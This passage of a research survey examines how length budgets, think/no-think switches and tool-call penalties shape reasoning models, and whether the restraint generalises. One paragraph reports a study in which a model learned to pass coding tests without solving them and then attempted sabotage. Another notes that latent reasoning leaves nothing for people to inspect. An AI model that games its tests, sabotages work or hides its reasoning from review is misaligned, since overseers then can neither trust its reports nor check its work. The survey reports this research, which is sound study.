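Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,200 tokens" to every training question, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

The reward penalizes an answer as much for being 500 tokens too short as for being 500 too long. If the prompt requests 3,600 tokens and a correct answer needs only 200, the 200-token answer scores −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of the requested length. The reward therefore encourages padding on easy questions.

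A second, shorter round of training turned the target into a ceiling:

reward = correctness × [0.5 + α × (budget − length)], kept between 0 and 1

A correct answer exactly on budget scores 0.5, and a shorter correct answer scores more. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by stopping before it reaches the right answer.

L1-Exact, the model from the first round, missed the requested length by about 3% on average in maths, but long and short answers cancel out in that figure. The root-mean-square error was 18%. On general-knowledge questions, which the training didn't include, even the average error was 41%. The second model, L1-Max, matched the accuracy of a model that had the same starting point and context limit but no length target. It also beat an ordinary instruct model of the same size at short lengths, scoring 46.2% across four maths tests with 720 tokens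 per answer, compared with 41.0% with 752.

There is little sign that the budget moved reasoning out of the block. The reward counts the whole output, and the ratio of reasoning tokens to solution tokens stayed fairly stable across budgets. At the shortest budgets, the solution was often just the final answer. The content of the reasoning did change. Words associated with self-correction and verification were about half as frequent in 512-token outputs as in 4,096-token ones. Words for drawing conclusions fell at least as sharply, while most words for exploring alternatives became relatively more common.

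Naver, a South Korean internet company, used both L1 rewards for its reasoning model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), training prompts set a maximum of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and about 100 with the ceiling reward, which was meant to shorten reasoning wherever possible.

Other commercial models offer similar settings. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits Google's Gemini with popularising an adjustable thinking budget, and *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer several levels of reasoning effort. The name of a setting doesn't reveal how it works. A developer could train effort levels with a reward like L1's, or with tags that change the penalty for a tool call, as in CARE-PO. Software could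 also cut the reasoning off at a limit. Aggarwal and Welleck tested a method that does this, and that can also prolong the reasoning by inserting "Wait". It scored 20 to 25 points below L1 at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens.

### An off switch

Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a think mode and a no-think mode in the same weights. In think mode, the model writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and then the answer. In no-think mode, the software that formats the prompt inserts an empty reasoning block, so the model begins with the answer.

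Developers usually teach the thinking and no-think modes by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples. Some examples contain long reasoning, others go straight to a solution, and a control token in the prompt marks which kind follows. This training doesn't penalise reasoning outside the thinking block, so the model learns to be brief in no-think mode only by imitating brief solutions.

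Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a think mode. The last figure in each cell is the number of times words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" appeared across all answers. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, no-think | Qwen3-8B, think |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.9%, 703 tokens, 0 words | 82.9%, 958 tokens, 646 words | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens, 83,703 words |
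| AIME 2024 | 6.7%, 1,729, 0 | 24.0%, 4,062, 184 | 63.3%, 11,395, 12,184 |
| GPQA | 30.2%, 775, 0 | 47.9%, 1,365, 616 | 59.1%, 7,451, 66,152 |

The paper's text assigns the 646 words to the AIME, but its tables place them under MATH-500.

Wang and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge answers from three sizes of Qwen3. It found reasoning outside the empty block in 92% to 100% of no-think answers, depending on the model and test.

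That result is weaker than it sounds, because the judge counted any chain of reasoning in the visible answer, and the only prompt the paper prints in full tells the model to "reason step by step". The published verdicts cover only Qwen3 models, but the judge would probably also find reasoning in an ordinary instruct model's 1,729-token answer to a competition problem. In the judged run, Qwen3-8B's no-think answers to the 30 AIME problems contained only 24 re-check words in total, yet the judge found reasoning in 98% of those answers.

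Qwen3's no-think mode nearly stops the re-checking but leaves a good deal of calculation, which seems to make up most of the remaining text. On the AIME, no-think answers were 36% as long as think-mode answers but had only 1.5% as many re-check words. On MATH-500, they were 22% as long and had 0.8% as many re-check words.

The accuracy gap between the two models is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same instruct model scores 75.0% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on the AIME. With those scores, Qwen3's advantage in no-think mode shrinks from 23 points to 8 on MATH-500 and from 17 to 11 on the AIME. Some of that advantage may come from Qwen3 being newer.

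### The matched comparison

To remove the difference between generations, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7B Qwen2.5 model in three ways, each time on 80,000 maths examples. They trained one version only on long reasoning, another only on direct solutions, and a hybrid on both in a ratio of about 5 to 4.

| Training examples | Mode | MATH-500 | Re-check words, MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
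| Reasoning only | Think | 86.7%, 4,341 tokens | 99,149 | 33.3%, 12,325 tokens |
| Direct only | No-think | 53.1%, 430 | 0 | 2.3%, 583 |
| Both | Think | 86.1%, 4,539 | 105,655 | 29.3%, 12,615 |
| Both | No-think | 77.4%, 2,971 | 64,622 | 23.3%, 5,744 |

The last AIME entry comes from an appendix table whose other figures match the hybrid model. The main comparison lists 5% and 854 tokens, which appear to be another model's results.

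The off switch barely works in this hybrid model. Its no-think answers kept 61% of the re-check words, so the re-checking moved into the answer along with the calculation.

The hybrid's no-think mode also scored 24 points higher on MATH-500 than the model trained only on direct solutions, but that model is a poor baseline for judging the value of the escaped reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 75% on the same test with 641 tokens, so the hybrid used more than four times as many tokens to gain about two points. The extra reasoning probably did help on the AIME, where the hybrid's 23.3% is well above both of the instruct model's scores.

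### The recipe for a cleaner switch

Wang and colleagues found four changes that shorten no-think answers. These are their results on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Change | No-think answers before | No-think answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 60.1%, 2,214 tokens | 63.9%, 776 tokens |
| Think and no-think examples from different questions (40,000 examples) | 62.1%, 1,438 | 61.8%, 943 |
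| Two no-think examples for each think example (80,000) | 63.2%, 1,086 | 66.8%, 761 |
| Reasoning examples first, then the mixture (20,000) | 60.1%, 2,214 | 47.3%, 871 |

Training on reasoning first shortened answers nearly as much as using seven times as many examples, but it lowered accuracy by 13 points. The loss disappeared only with 140,000 examples. Using different questions sometimes lowered accuracy too, by seven points in the run with 80,000 examples.

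Their final recipe trains on reasoning first and uses 140,000 examples. It keeps both kinds of answer to each question because this doubles the number of examples a fixed set of questions can supply. They compared it with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples. MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions on science and maths.

| No-think mode | MATH-500 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no extra training | 75.4%, 641 tokens, 0 re-check words | 66.3%, 427 tokens, 18 words |
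| Mixed training | 63.2%, 1,086, 5,917 | 81.0%, 2,014, 24,653 |
| Final recipe | 63.6%, 586, 522 | 60.6%, 957, 4,017 |

The paper's main result is a cut from 5,917 words to 522. A second evaluation of the recipe found 1,535 words, so the reduction is between 74% and 91%. Accuracy on MATH-500 didn't fall, but accuracy on MMLU-STEM fell 20 points, to below that of the untouched instruct model.

The size of the original leak is uncertain too. Training on roughly the same mixture of 80,000 examples produced no-think answers of 1,086 tokens here and 2,971 tokens in the matched comparison. The models may have had different starting points, which could explain the difference, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which version of Qwen2.5 the matched models started from.

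### A habit that escapes, or useful working?

If the leaked reasoning were only a habit, removing it would not lower accuracy. That is roughly what happened on MATH-500 with the final recipe. Similarly, on GPQA, a Llama model trained on 80,000 mixed examples wrote 987 tokens per no-think answer and scored 31.2%, while one trained on 140,000 wrote 3,353 tokens and scored 31.7%.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026), by several of the same researchers, also supports the habit reading. Its method sends each response through a part of the network reserved for that response's mode, so the two modes share fewer weights. No-think answers were shorter and contained less leaked reasoning than those of ordinary hybrid models, and in the main tests they were also more accurate.

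The 20-point loss on MMLU-STEM is the best evidence in the other direction. The mixed model was nearly as accurate there in no-think mode as in think mode (81.0% against 84.7%), but only while its no-think answers still contained reasoning. Reasoning this useful isn't overuse, but the switch still failed, because a user who asked for a quick answer didn't get one.

Reinforcement learning in no-think mode tests this more directly. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models with thinking switched off, rewarding only correct answers. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model in think mode. Its no-think answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words that signal re-checking rose from 1.3 per answer to 13.

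Zhu and colleagues tested whether the returning reasoning caused the gain by changing the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it writes. They ran the original model on the same text in both modes and picked out eight directions at each layer along which its activations differed between the modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%. The original model scored 19%, so about three-quarters of the gain disappeared. Answers shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Replacing activations along the eight directions in which they varied most removed only 22% of the gain, and replacing them along random directions removed none. Each condition had only 180 attempts, so these shares are rough.

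Liu and Honavar found a similar dependence in Qwen3 and MiniCPM models under three training methods. They estimated that between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gained in no-think mode depended on a single direction in the models' activations that separates think mode from no-think mode. Two models had become worse with training, and their activations had moved away from think mode. Reversing that movement raised their accuracy, whereas general damage from the intervention would have lowered it.

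In these experiments, the reasoning came back because it helped. Zhu and colleagues found that correct answers to a question resembled think-mode text slightly more than wrong answers to the same question did. GRPO reinforces correct answers, so it gradually strengthened the resemblance. When they shuffled the advantages within each group of answers, a single training step no longer moved the model towards think mode.

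The same study found that only a few attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text, attend strongly to the empty reasoning block. When Zhu and colleagues prevented the 5% of heads that attended to it most from accessing it, the original model's next-token predictions moved 72% of the way towards think mode, compared with 3% when they did the same to random heads. The off switch therefore suppresses a way of reasoning that the weights still contain.

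Both readings are partly right. The leaked reasoning seems to be mostly waste on MATH-500 and mostly useful on the AIME and MMLU-STEM. Gradually shortening one model's no-think answers and recording which questions it then gets wrong would separate wasted from useful reasoning better than comparing models with different training.

### Letting the model choose

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, trained DeepSeek-R1 distilled models to decide for themselves whether to reason. The model makes the decision with its first token, which either closes the reasoning block at once or begins the reasoning. Training used

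advantage = correctness − original model's accuracy on the question + 0.05 if the block is empty

Suppose the model solves a question 95% of the time with reasoning and 92% without. The bonus for skipping reasoning lifts the second figure to 97%, so training favours skipping. If the figures are 60% and 30%, training favours reasoning by a wide margin.

The original models almost never skipped their reasoning, so ordinary sampling would have produced almost no rollouts without reasoning to compare with the rest during training. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of all rollouts to start with an empty reasoning block.

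| Test | 7B, before | 7B, after AdaptThink | Answers with an empty block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9%, 682 tokens | 91.0%, 309 tokens | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2%, 3,674 | 92.0%, 1,875 | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5%, 10,306 | 55.6%, 8,599 | 6.3% |

The model skipped its reasoning mainly on questions it could answer without it. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions unlike the maths in its training, it skipped reasoning only 16% of the time.

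The forced rollouts may matter more than the bonus. With the bonus set to zero, the 1.5B model still skipped its reasoning on 70% of GSM8K problems and 50% of MATH-500 problems, and its average accuracy was higher than with any bonus. Under plain GRPO, which never sampled an empty block, MATH-500 answers shrank only to about 3,500 tokens and then grew again. This supports the idea that a nearly universal habit can survive because training never samples the alternative, as conjectured for the image model that kept calling its tools.

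Since the bonus depends only on the first token, the model could earn it and then reason in the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by looking for words such as "Wait" in answers that followed an empty thinking block. The share of answers containing such a word rose from 0.9% to 4.2% for the 7B model and fell slightly, from 8.2% to 7.9%, for the 1.5B model. Both models' answers became about a quarter longer, so a little of the reasoning may have moved into them.

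AutoThink, a related method, leaked much more reasoning into its no-think answers. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) tested the model from AutoThink's first training stage on the 2024 AIME. Answers that counted as no-think averaged 10,845 tokens, against 11,976 for answers that counted as thinking. The reward was higher for correct answers with the no-think marker, and the model produced the marker and reasoned anyway. This is the clearest case of displacement under any of these controls. It fits the definition of a shallow exploit, although nobody has shown how quickly it would fade under a corrected reward.

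Later methods mostly try to make the choice of mode more reliable. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes routing collapse, in which a mode with a slight advantage gets sampled more, earns more reward and eventually drives out the others. Its remedy includes a forced warm-up and a penalty for unbalanced use of the modes. It also sets a hard length cap for each mode, which limits how much reasoning can move into a short answer. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) scores the token that selects the mode separately from the rest of the answer. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) turns reasoning into a tool call, so the decision can be observed and rewarded directly during training.

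*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports that its model skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and was more accurate when it skipped than when it reasoned. The model skips on the easier questions, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that skipping helps.

Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning has had mixed success. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) trains on equal numbers of correct short and long answers, and one round was typically enough to teach both modes without hurting accuracy. In *Ada-RS* (2026), which tested Qwen3-8B on tool-calling tasks, training by imitation reduced the share of questions on which the model reasoned to about half, but its outputs stayed long. Training on simple preference pairs left it reasoning on every question, even though a similar method had removed most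 of ReTool-32B's Python calls. Filtering the training samples with a reward for efficiency sharply reduced how often it reasoned.

### Other places the work could go

Penalties on tool calls leave similar gaps. A model penalized for each call could put several searches into one call, which would lower its call count without reducing how much it searches. CARE-PO's judge treated a call as wasteful if the model could have merged it with a neighbouring one, so this packing would register as an improvement. Packing might still save time or money if each call is slow or expensive. Researchers would need to count queries as well as calls to detect it.

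A model can also do in text the work it would otherwise do with a tool, which is how Fang and Sun explain AdaTIR's results when tools are forbidden. Reporting the number of reasoning tokens alongside the number of tool calls would show whether a penalty reduced the total work or shifted it from tool calls to text.

It is unclear whether shorter visible reasoning records less of the computation behind an answer. L1-Max beat an ordinary model at the same length, perhaps because its writing was more efficient, or perhaps because more of the computation happened outside the text. Token counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by deleting or altering steps in the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If answers depended less on the text after a length penalty than before it, some of the computation would probably have moved out of the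 text.

*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) deliberately moves some reasoning out of view. At each turn, its agent either writes out its reasoning or uses a fixed-length block of latent states, which are internal vectors that never become words. The latent blocks are meant for routine turns, and the agent can still write out its reasoning for harder decisions. A low count of reasoning tokens therefore doesn't show that the agent did little computation, and the latent turns leave no text for a person to check.

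## Does the restraint carry over to unfamiliar tasks, tools and prompts?

Most of the models described so far were tested on questions much like their training questions. CARE-PO's 9B model stayed restrained on unfamiliar search questions, to the point of skipping searches it needed. Changing the prompt, tools or subject is a harder test. There is very little evidence on how models trained with a penalty per call would handle such changes, although related experiments give hints. Researchers have tested length penalties much more directly.

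### Misleading tags in the prompt

The web-index tag that set off searches on maths problems was one of six that Yang and colleagues tried, each in its own training run. They put the three tags that suggested web search on the factual questions, and the three that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, on the maths problems. Each run lasted 30 steps, or about two passes through the 1,000 questions.

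All three search tags led to needless searches on maths problems. The maths problems used for training came from DeepMath, not GSM8K.

| Tag on factual questions in training | DeepMath search rate, with / without tag | GSM8K search rate, with / without tag | GSM8K, after training with the judge's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| "Reference" label | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
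| Instruction on answer format | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% |

The web-index tag had the largest effect, 39.2 points on GSM8K. The answer-format instruction also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Searches probably can't explain all of that drop, since the search rate was only 9.5%.

The programming tags had no comparable effect on Python calls. On the factual questions, the largest difference was 5.2 points, and a model trained without tags showed a difference of 4.1. Yang and colleagues suggest that a tag becomes associated with a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool reliably. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

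One well-learned tool and one poorly learned one are weak evidence for that conclusion. Zeng and colleagues found that this model already tended to call Python on maths before any further training. If it did so on most of the problems here, training had few new calls to reinforce, and the tag had little to become associated with. The effect would then depend on whether the model is still acquiring the behaviour, not on how skilled it is.

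The tag's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put the programming tags on the factual questions instead, searches on DeepMath rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well.

Consistency also mattered. With the answer-format instruction, the effect on DeepMath was still 11.7 points when 80% of the tagged training questions were factual, but it was zero at 70%. It was 1.4 points at 60% and 2.1 points at 50%, which gives some idea of the noise in single runs. The drop from 11.7 to zero looks too large to be noise of that size, but Yang and colleagues varied the percentage only for this tag. Bouton's rats also formed a habit only when the tone was a reliable signal.

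The judge's penalty kept searches close to zero on both sets of maths problems. This is limited evidence that the restraint generalises, because the judge treated any web search on a maths problem as unnecessary. The model could avoid the penalty by learning never to search on maths, without learning to ignore tags or work out when a search would help. The tests also used the same tags as the training. A better test would put new tags on a mix of questions, only some of which the model could answer from memory.

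Yang and colleagues report the penalised models' results only on maths. The models might also have searched less on factual questions, even when searching would have helped, and maths scores wouldn't show this. Every run also started from the same instruction-tuned model, so the penalty was preventing a habit from forming rather than removing one that had already been trained.

### New tools

An agent can also carry an old habit into a setting where it has better options. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolAnchor*, studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose training centred on text tools such as web search and web browsing. They gave it three new tools: one that describes an image, one that locates objects in it, and one that crops part of it and searches for matching images. They compared its tool calls with those of two general-purpose models on 100 questions that required visual search.

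| Average calls per question | Tongyi DeepResearch | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Web browsing | 9.6 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| The three image tools together | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Liu and colleagues call this behavioural inertia. The agent did use the new tools, and it called the image descriptor about as often as Gemini did. But image tools made up only 8% of its calls, compared with 26% for Gemini and 38% for Qwen. Call counts don't show how many of the 24 searches were wasted. The comparison also leaves out the agent before its search training, which would best show whether that training caused the difference.

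In another experiment, they took 100 of the agent's failed attempts at visual search, had Gemini rewrite one decision in each, and let the agent continue from there. It then succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 11% when it resumed from its own decision. Gemini could change any step of the reasoning, though, not just the choice of tool. Success also rose from 4% to 9% on text questions, so inertia with the image tools can't be the whole explanation.

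Liu and colleagues don't describe any penalty on tool calls in the agent's earlier training. Their results therefore show what happens to overuse when the tools change, but give little evidence about whether a correction for overuse would survive that change.

### Renamed and forbidden tools

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up places, phone numbers and ticket prices with twelve tools, then changed those tools. They trained one version to imitate worked examples and another with GRPO, using a reward for correct and properly formatted answers and no penalty for tool calls.

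GRPO training raised accuracy from 29% to 91% and reduced tool calls from 3.7 to 2.7 per task, presumably because the model made fewer mistakes along the way. Lv and colleagues then replaced the names of three tools, one at a time, with random strings such as "Tool_a2fb", leaving only the description to show what the tool did. The GRPO model still made 2.6 to 2.7 calls per task, and its accuracy was between 79% and 91%.

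The imitation-trained model also made about as many calls as before (2.9), but its accuracy fell from 82% to between 60% and 68%. Measuring only the number of calls can therefore miss a large loss of skill.

Lv and colleagues then kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid the old use, and added a new tool that did the old tool's job. The imitation-trained model kept calling the forbidden tool. If the published figures are shares of all calls, those calls made up 22%, 8% or 23% of the total, depending on which tool they changed. For the GRPO model, the figures were 6%, 0.1% and 5%.

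For the ticket-price tool, the GRPO model's figure rose from about 1% early in training to 5% at the end, so longer training seems to have made the model more inclined to use the old name. The trap also lowered accuracy to between 64% and 74%, a larger drop than the forbidden calls can easily explain. For two of the three tools, the model made about 0.25 fewer calls per task than usual, so it may have been skipping the step instead of switching to the new tool.

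The same GRPO model adapted well when the change was explicit or helpful. When an error message named a replacement tool, the GRPO model usually switched quickly, while the imitation-trained model often continued as though the old call had worked. When Lv and colleagues added a tool that did the work of two others, the GRPO model used it and made the fewest calls of the models tested. Both models did badly when the required order of the tools was reversed, even though the documentation gave the new order.

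### When trying a tool is useful

Restraint could itself do harm with unfamiliar tools, because a model may have to try a tool and see the error before it can use it properly. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps such as a shop and a music service. They compared plain GRPO with MatchTIR, which rewards individual calls for matching those in a reference solution. Some test tasks needed only apps from training, and 417 needed at least one new app.

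| Training | 4B model, familiar apps | 4B model, new apps | 9B model, familiar apps | 9B model, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3% | 56.8% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| MatchTIR | 69.1% | 54.0% | 75.6% | 58.3% |
| ToolCompass | 70.6% | 64.8% | 78.2% | 70.0% |

MatchTIR improved results on familiar apps and made them slightly worse on new ones. The loss at each model size was 12 tasks out of 417, which could be chance. But Fang and colleagues tested five methods that give feedback on individual steps, each at both sizes. In nine of those ten comparisons, the method did better than GRPO on familiar apps, and in nine it did worse on new ones.

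On tasks with new apps, MatchTIR made 20.9 calls on average, compared with 31.6 for GRPO. It also made fewer exploratory calls that helped it find or correct its next step (4.2, compared with 10.5). In two example tasks, it stopped before taking the final actions the user had asked for.

Fang and colleagues conclude that training should guide trials rather than suppress them. Their method adds a term to the training objective that makes the model represent calls with the same purpose in similar ways, such as searching for products in one app and songs in another. It doesn't penalize calls, but the model still made fewer than under GRPO (26.5), because unproductive trials fell from 12.8 per task to 4.1 while useful ones rose to 12.6. Making fewer calls is therefore not harmful in itself, as long as the calls that disappear are unproductive.

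Suppressed trials may not explain MatchTIR's losses. The method rewards a model for following known routes, which could hurt it on new apps however many calls it makes. MatchTIR also doesn't penalize the number of calls. A fixed penalty per call would penalize the first try of an unfamiliar tool as much as the fifth repeat of a useless search, so the same danger seems plausible, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

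### Brevity outside mathematics

Length penalties are easier to test for transfer, because researchers usually apply them on maths and can then test the model on other tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B reasoning model from Xiaomi on 113,000 maths problems, penalising length only on problems that the model solved in all eight attempts.

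On those problems, responses up to the median length had no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rose linearly to a full point for the longest response. If the median was 4,000 tokens and the longest response had 8,000, a response of 6,000 tokens lost half a point. The token count included the final answer, so the model couldn't avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning there, as models in no-think mode often do.

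| Test | Subject | Change in accuracy or score (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Maths | −1.7 | −31.7% |
| MATH-500 | Maths | −0.8 | −41.6% |
| GPQA | Science | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | +1.1 | −33.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | +3.7 | −31.8% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | +0.9 | −22.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −1.3 | −22.1% |

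Most of the brevity carried over, with little effect on accuracy. About 18% of the model's programming answers had previously exceeded the length limit and now fitted within it, so the gain in programming doesn't mean that the model became a better programmer.

Several other methods show the same pattern after training only on maths. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports shorter answers with minimal loss of accuracy on tests that included science, common sense, programming and long documents. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) also reports shorter answers on general reasoning and open-ended requests, with the same or slightly better performance. In *SmartThinker* (2026), models of two sizes became briefer and more accurate on general knowledge and programming.

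*ETR* (2026) bases its reward on how the model's uncertainty changes as it reasons, not directly on length. The reward was never applied to programming tasks in training. Yet on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the 7B DeepSeek-R1 distilled model's answers shrank from 3,976 tokens to 1,058, while accuracy stayed at 75.0%.

These results count against the idea that the penalties suppress long reasoning only on maths. They are less informative about other kinds of change, because most of the tests still use single questions with checkable answers, much like those in training. A restraint that depended on that format would also appear in these tests.

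### When brevity stayed in maths

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) taught brevity by imitation instead of a penalty, and got a different result. They took 1,000 hard problems, mostly maths, and checked how much of a reasoning model's working an ordinary instruct model needed to reach the right answer. If the instruct model needed none, the training example gave the answer directly. If it needed only the first few steps, the example kept just those. Otherwise, the example kept the full reasoning.

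The table also includes a comparison by Fan and colleagues in which the models imitated full solutions from the same collection of problems, without any encouragement to be brief.

| Model | Hint Tuning, maths | Hint Tuning, programming | Hint Tuning, science | Full solutions, programming | Full solutions, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −34% | −24% | −13% | −16% | −14% |
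| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | −35% | +41% | +23% | +27% | +14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | −30% | +28% | +34% | +12% | +32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | −27% | +17% | +44% | +6% | +27% |

After training, all four models used fewer tokens per answer in maths, but three of them used more on programming and science. Fan and colleagues see this as a strength, since the training doesn't force the models to be brief on unfamiliar subjects.

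The same three models also wrote more on these subjects after imitating full solutions, so the extra length probably came from the imitation rather than from the models adapting to the questions' difficulty. The extra length didn't reliably improve accuracy either. On science, accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the 7B model and 2.0 for the 14B model, but rose by 2.5 for the 32B model. The 32B model also gained 9.3 points on programming, but it gained 9.0 after imitating full solutions.

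The 7B model in this table is the same one that became much briefer on programming tasks when trained with *ETR*'s reward. A reward may change something general, such as how readily the model rechecks its work, while imitation may teach it which kinds of problem get short answers. The gap between the imitation-trained and GRPO models in the tool-renaming tests fits this explanation. But HumanEval is much easier than the LiveCodeBench problems that Fan and colleagues used, so the contrast may partly reflect the choice of test. Training the same model both ways on the same problems would show whether the training method causes the difference.

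Context can also shorten reasoning without any training. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B wrote nearly 3.6 times fewer reasoning tokens on programming problems in a multi-turn conversation than on the same problems alone. If a penalised model reasons briefly in a long conversation, the penalty may contribute little to that brevity. To find out, researchers would need to run the model without the penalty on the same conversation.

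### From single answers to agent tasks

Agent tasks differ more from the maths problems, because the model works through many rounds of actions and results. Li and colleagues report that training a model to be brief on ordinary reasoning problems cut its rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by 13%. Training a model to be brief directly on agent tasks cut its rounds by 52% and its tokens by 67%, and shortened its answers outside agent tasks by up to 44%. Some restraint therefore carries over in both directions, but a model trained to be brief only on single questions still uses most of the rounds it used before.

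Research on a more serious behaviour gives another reason to test agent tasks separately. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, such as by passing tests without solving the problem. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. More varied safety training was effective. The parallel is loose, because needless searching is a much milder problem and a penalty on tool calls works differently from safety training. Still, anyone who trains a model to search less on single questions would be wise to count its searches in long agent tasks too.

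## Does the old habit remain in the network, and how easily does it return?

A penalised model that shows restraint in every test may still have its old habit, because nobody can test every setting. Researchers can also look inside the network, or train the model further and see how quickly the habit returns. Both approaches have given clear results on related questions, such as whether a model has really lost a skill or a set of facts. Researchers have done much less work on habits that a penalty has corrected.

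### A direction for reasoning length

Some features of a text correspond to a direction in a model's activations, and adding a little of that direction strengthens the feature. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, found a direction of this kind for reasoning length. They gave 1,000 GSM8K training problems to DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They set aside the answers with more than 1,000 reasoning tokens and those with fewer than 100, then computed at every layer

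direction = average activation in the long answers − average activation in the short answers

Adding a small multiple of this direction while the models worked on new problems made their reasoning longer, and subtracting it made their reasoning shorter. This worked on hard competition problems as well as on GSM8K, and the middle layers had the most influence.

Sun and colleagues then looked for the attention heads whose output pointed most strongly towards short reasoning, and edited the top 2%. The edit is

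new W = W × (I − v vᵀ)

where W is the matrix through which a head writes its output, I is the identity matrix and v is the direction scaled to length 1. This deletes whatever the head writes along the direction and leaves the rest of its output alone. It changes only 0.1% of the model's parameters.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, before / after | Shortest 5% of GSM8K answers, before / after | Average length, all answers |
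|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 90.8% / 93.5% | 77 / 95 tokens | +3.5% |
| 8B | 82.3% / 89.0% | 73 / 93 tokens | +3.6% |
| 1.5B | 79.2% / 83.3% | 79 / 97 tokens | −6.7% |

The edit was meant to stop the models from giving hasty answers, which is the opposite of a length penalty's purpose. It lengthened the shortest answers by about a quarter but barely changed the average length. It also raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on a set of elementary multiple-choice questions from 68.5% to 86.2%, partly because the unedited model sometimes ignored the choices.

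With a control this simple, a model's reasoning can get shorter while the model keeps the mechanisms that produce long reasoning. If penalty training mainly moves a model along this direction, the model can still write the re-checks it used to write, and a small shift in the opposite direction would bring them back.

Penalty training probably does something more selective than the uniform push of steering. Steering towards brevity lowered accuracy in all three models. Training with DDCA, the penalty that compares lengths only among correct answers, shortened the same 1.5B model's answers on MATH-500 by 30%, and accuracy rose slightly. However, DDCA also gave the model more practice at maths, which could hide a loss of accuracy from the penalty.

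*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports a gentler kind of steering, towards or away from the activations associated with finishing an answer. At small strengths, it changed output length while accuracy changed by only about 1%. At large strengths, the extra length no longer reflected useful work, and more outputs ran in loops. Because steering can make an answer longer just by breaking it, anyone who uses it to look for a lost habit has to read the outputs.

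The obvious next experiment is to compare these directions before and after length training, but searches found no 2026 study that did so. In the closest work, Zhu and colleagues found that outcome-only training brought reasoning back in no-think mode, largely along directions that already separated the two modes in the original model. This shows that training can lengthen reasoning by using directions already in the model, but a penalty may not shorten it the same way.

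A proper comparison would find the direction in the original model's activations that corresponds to reasoning length, then measure how far the penalty had shifted the activations along it. If the penalty did no more than this, reversing the shift should restore the old re-checks. The comparison would also need to apply the same reverse shift to an ordinary instruct model. If that model started re-checking too, the result would be only weak evidence that the penalized model had kept its old habit.

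### Hidden or erased?

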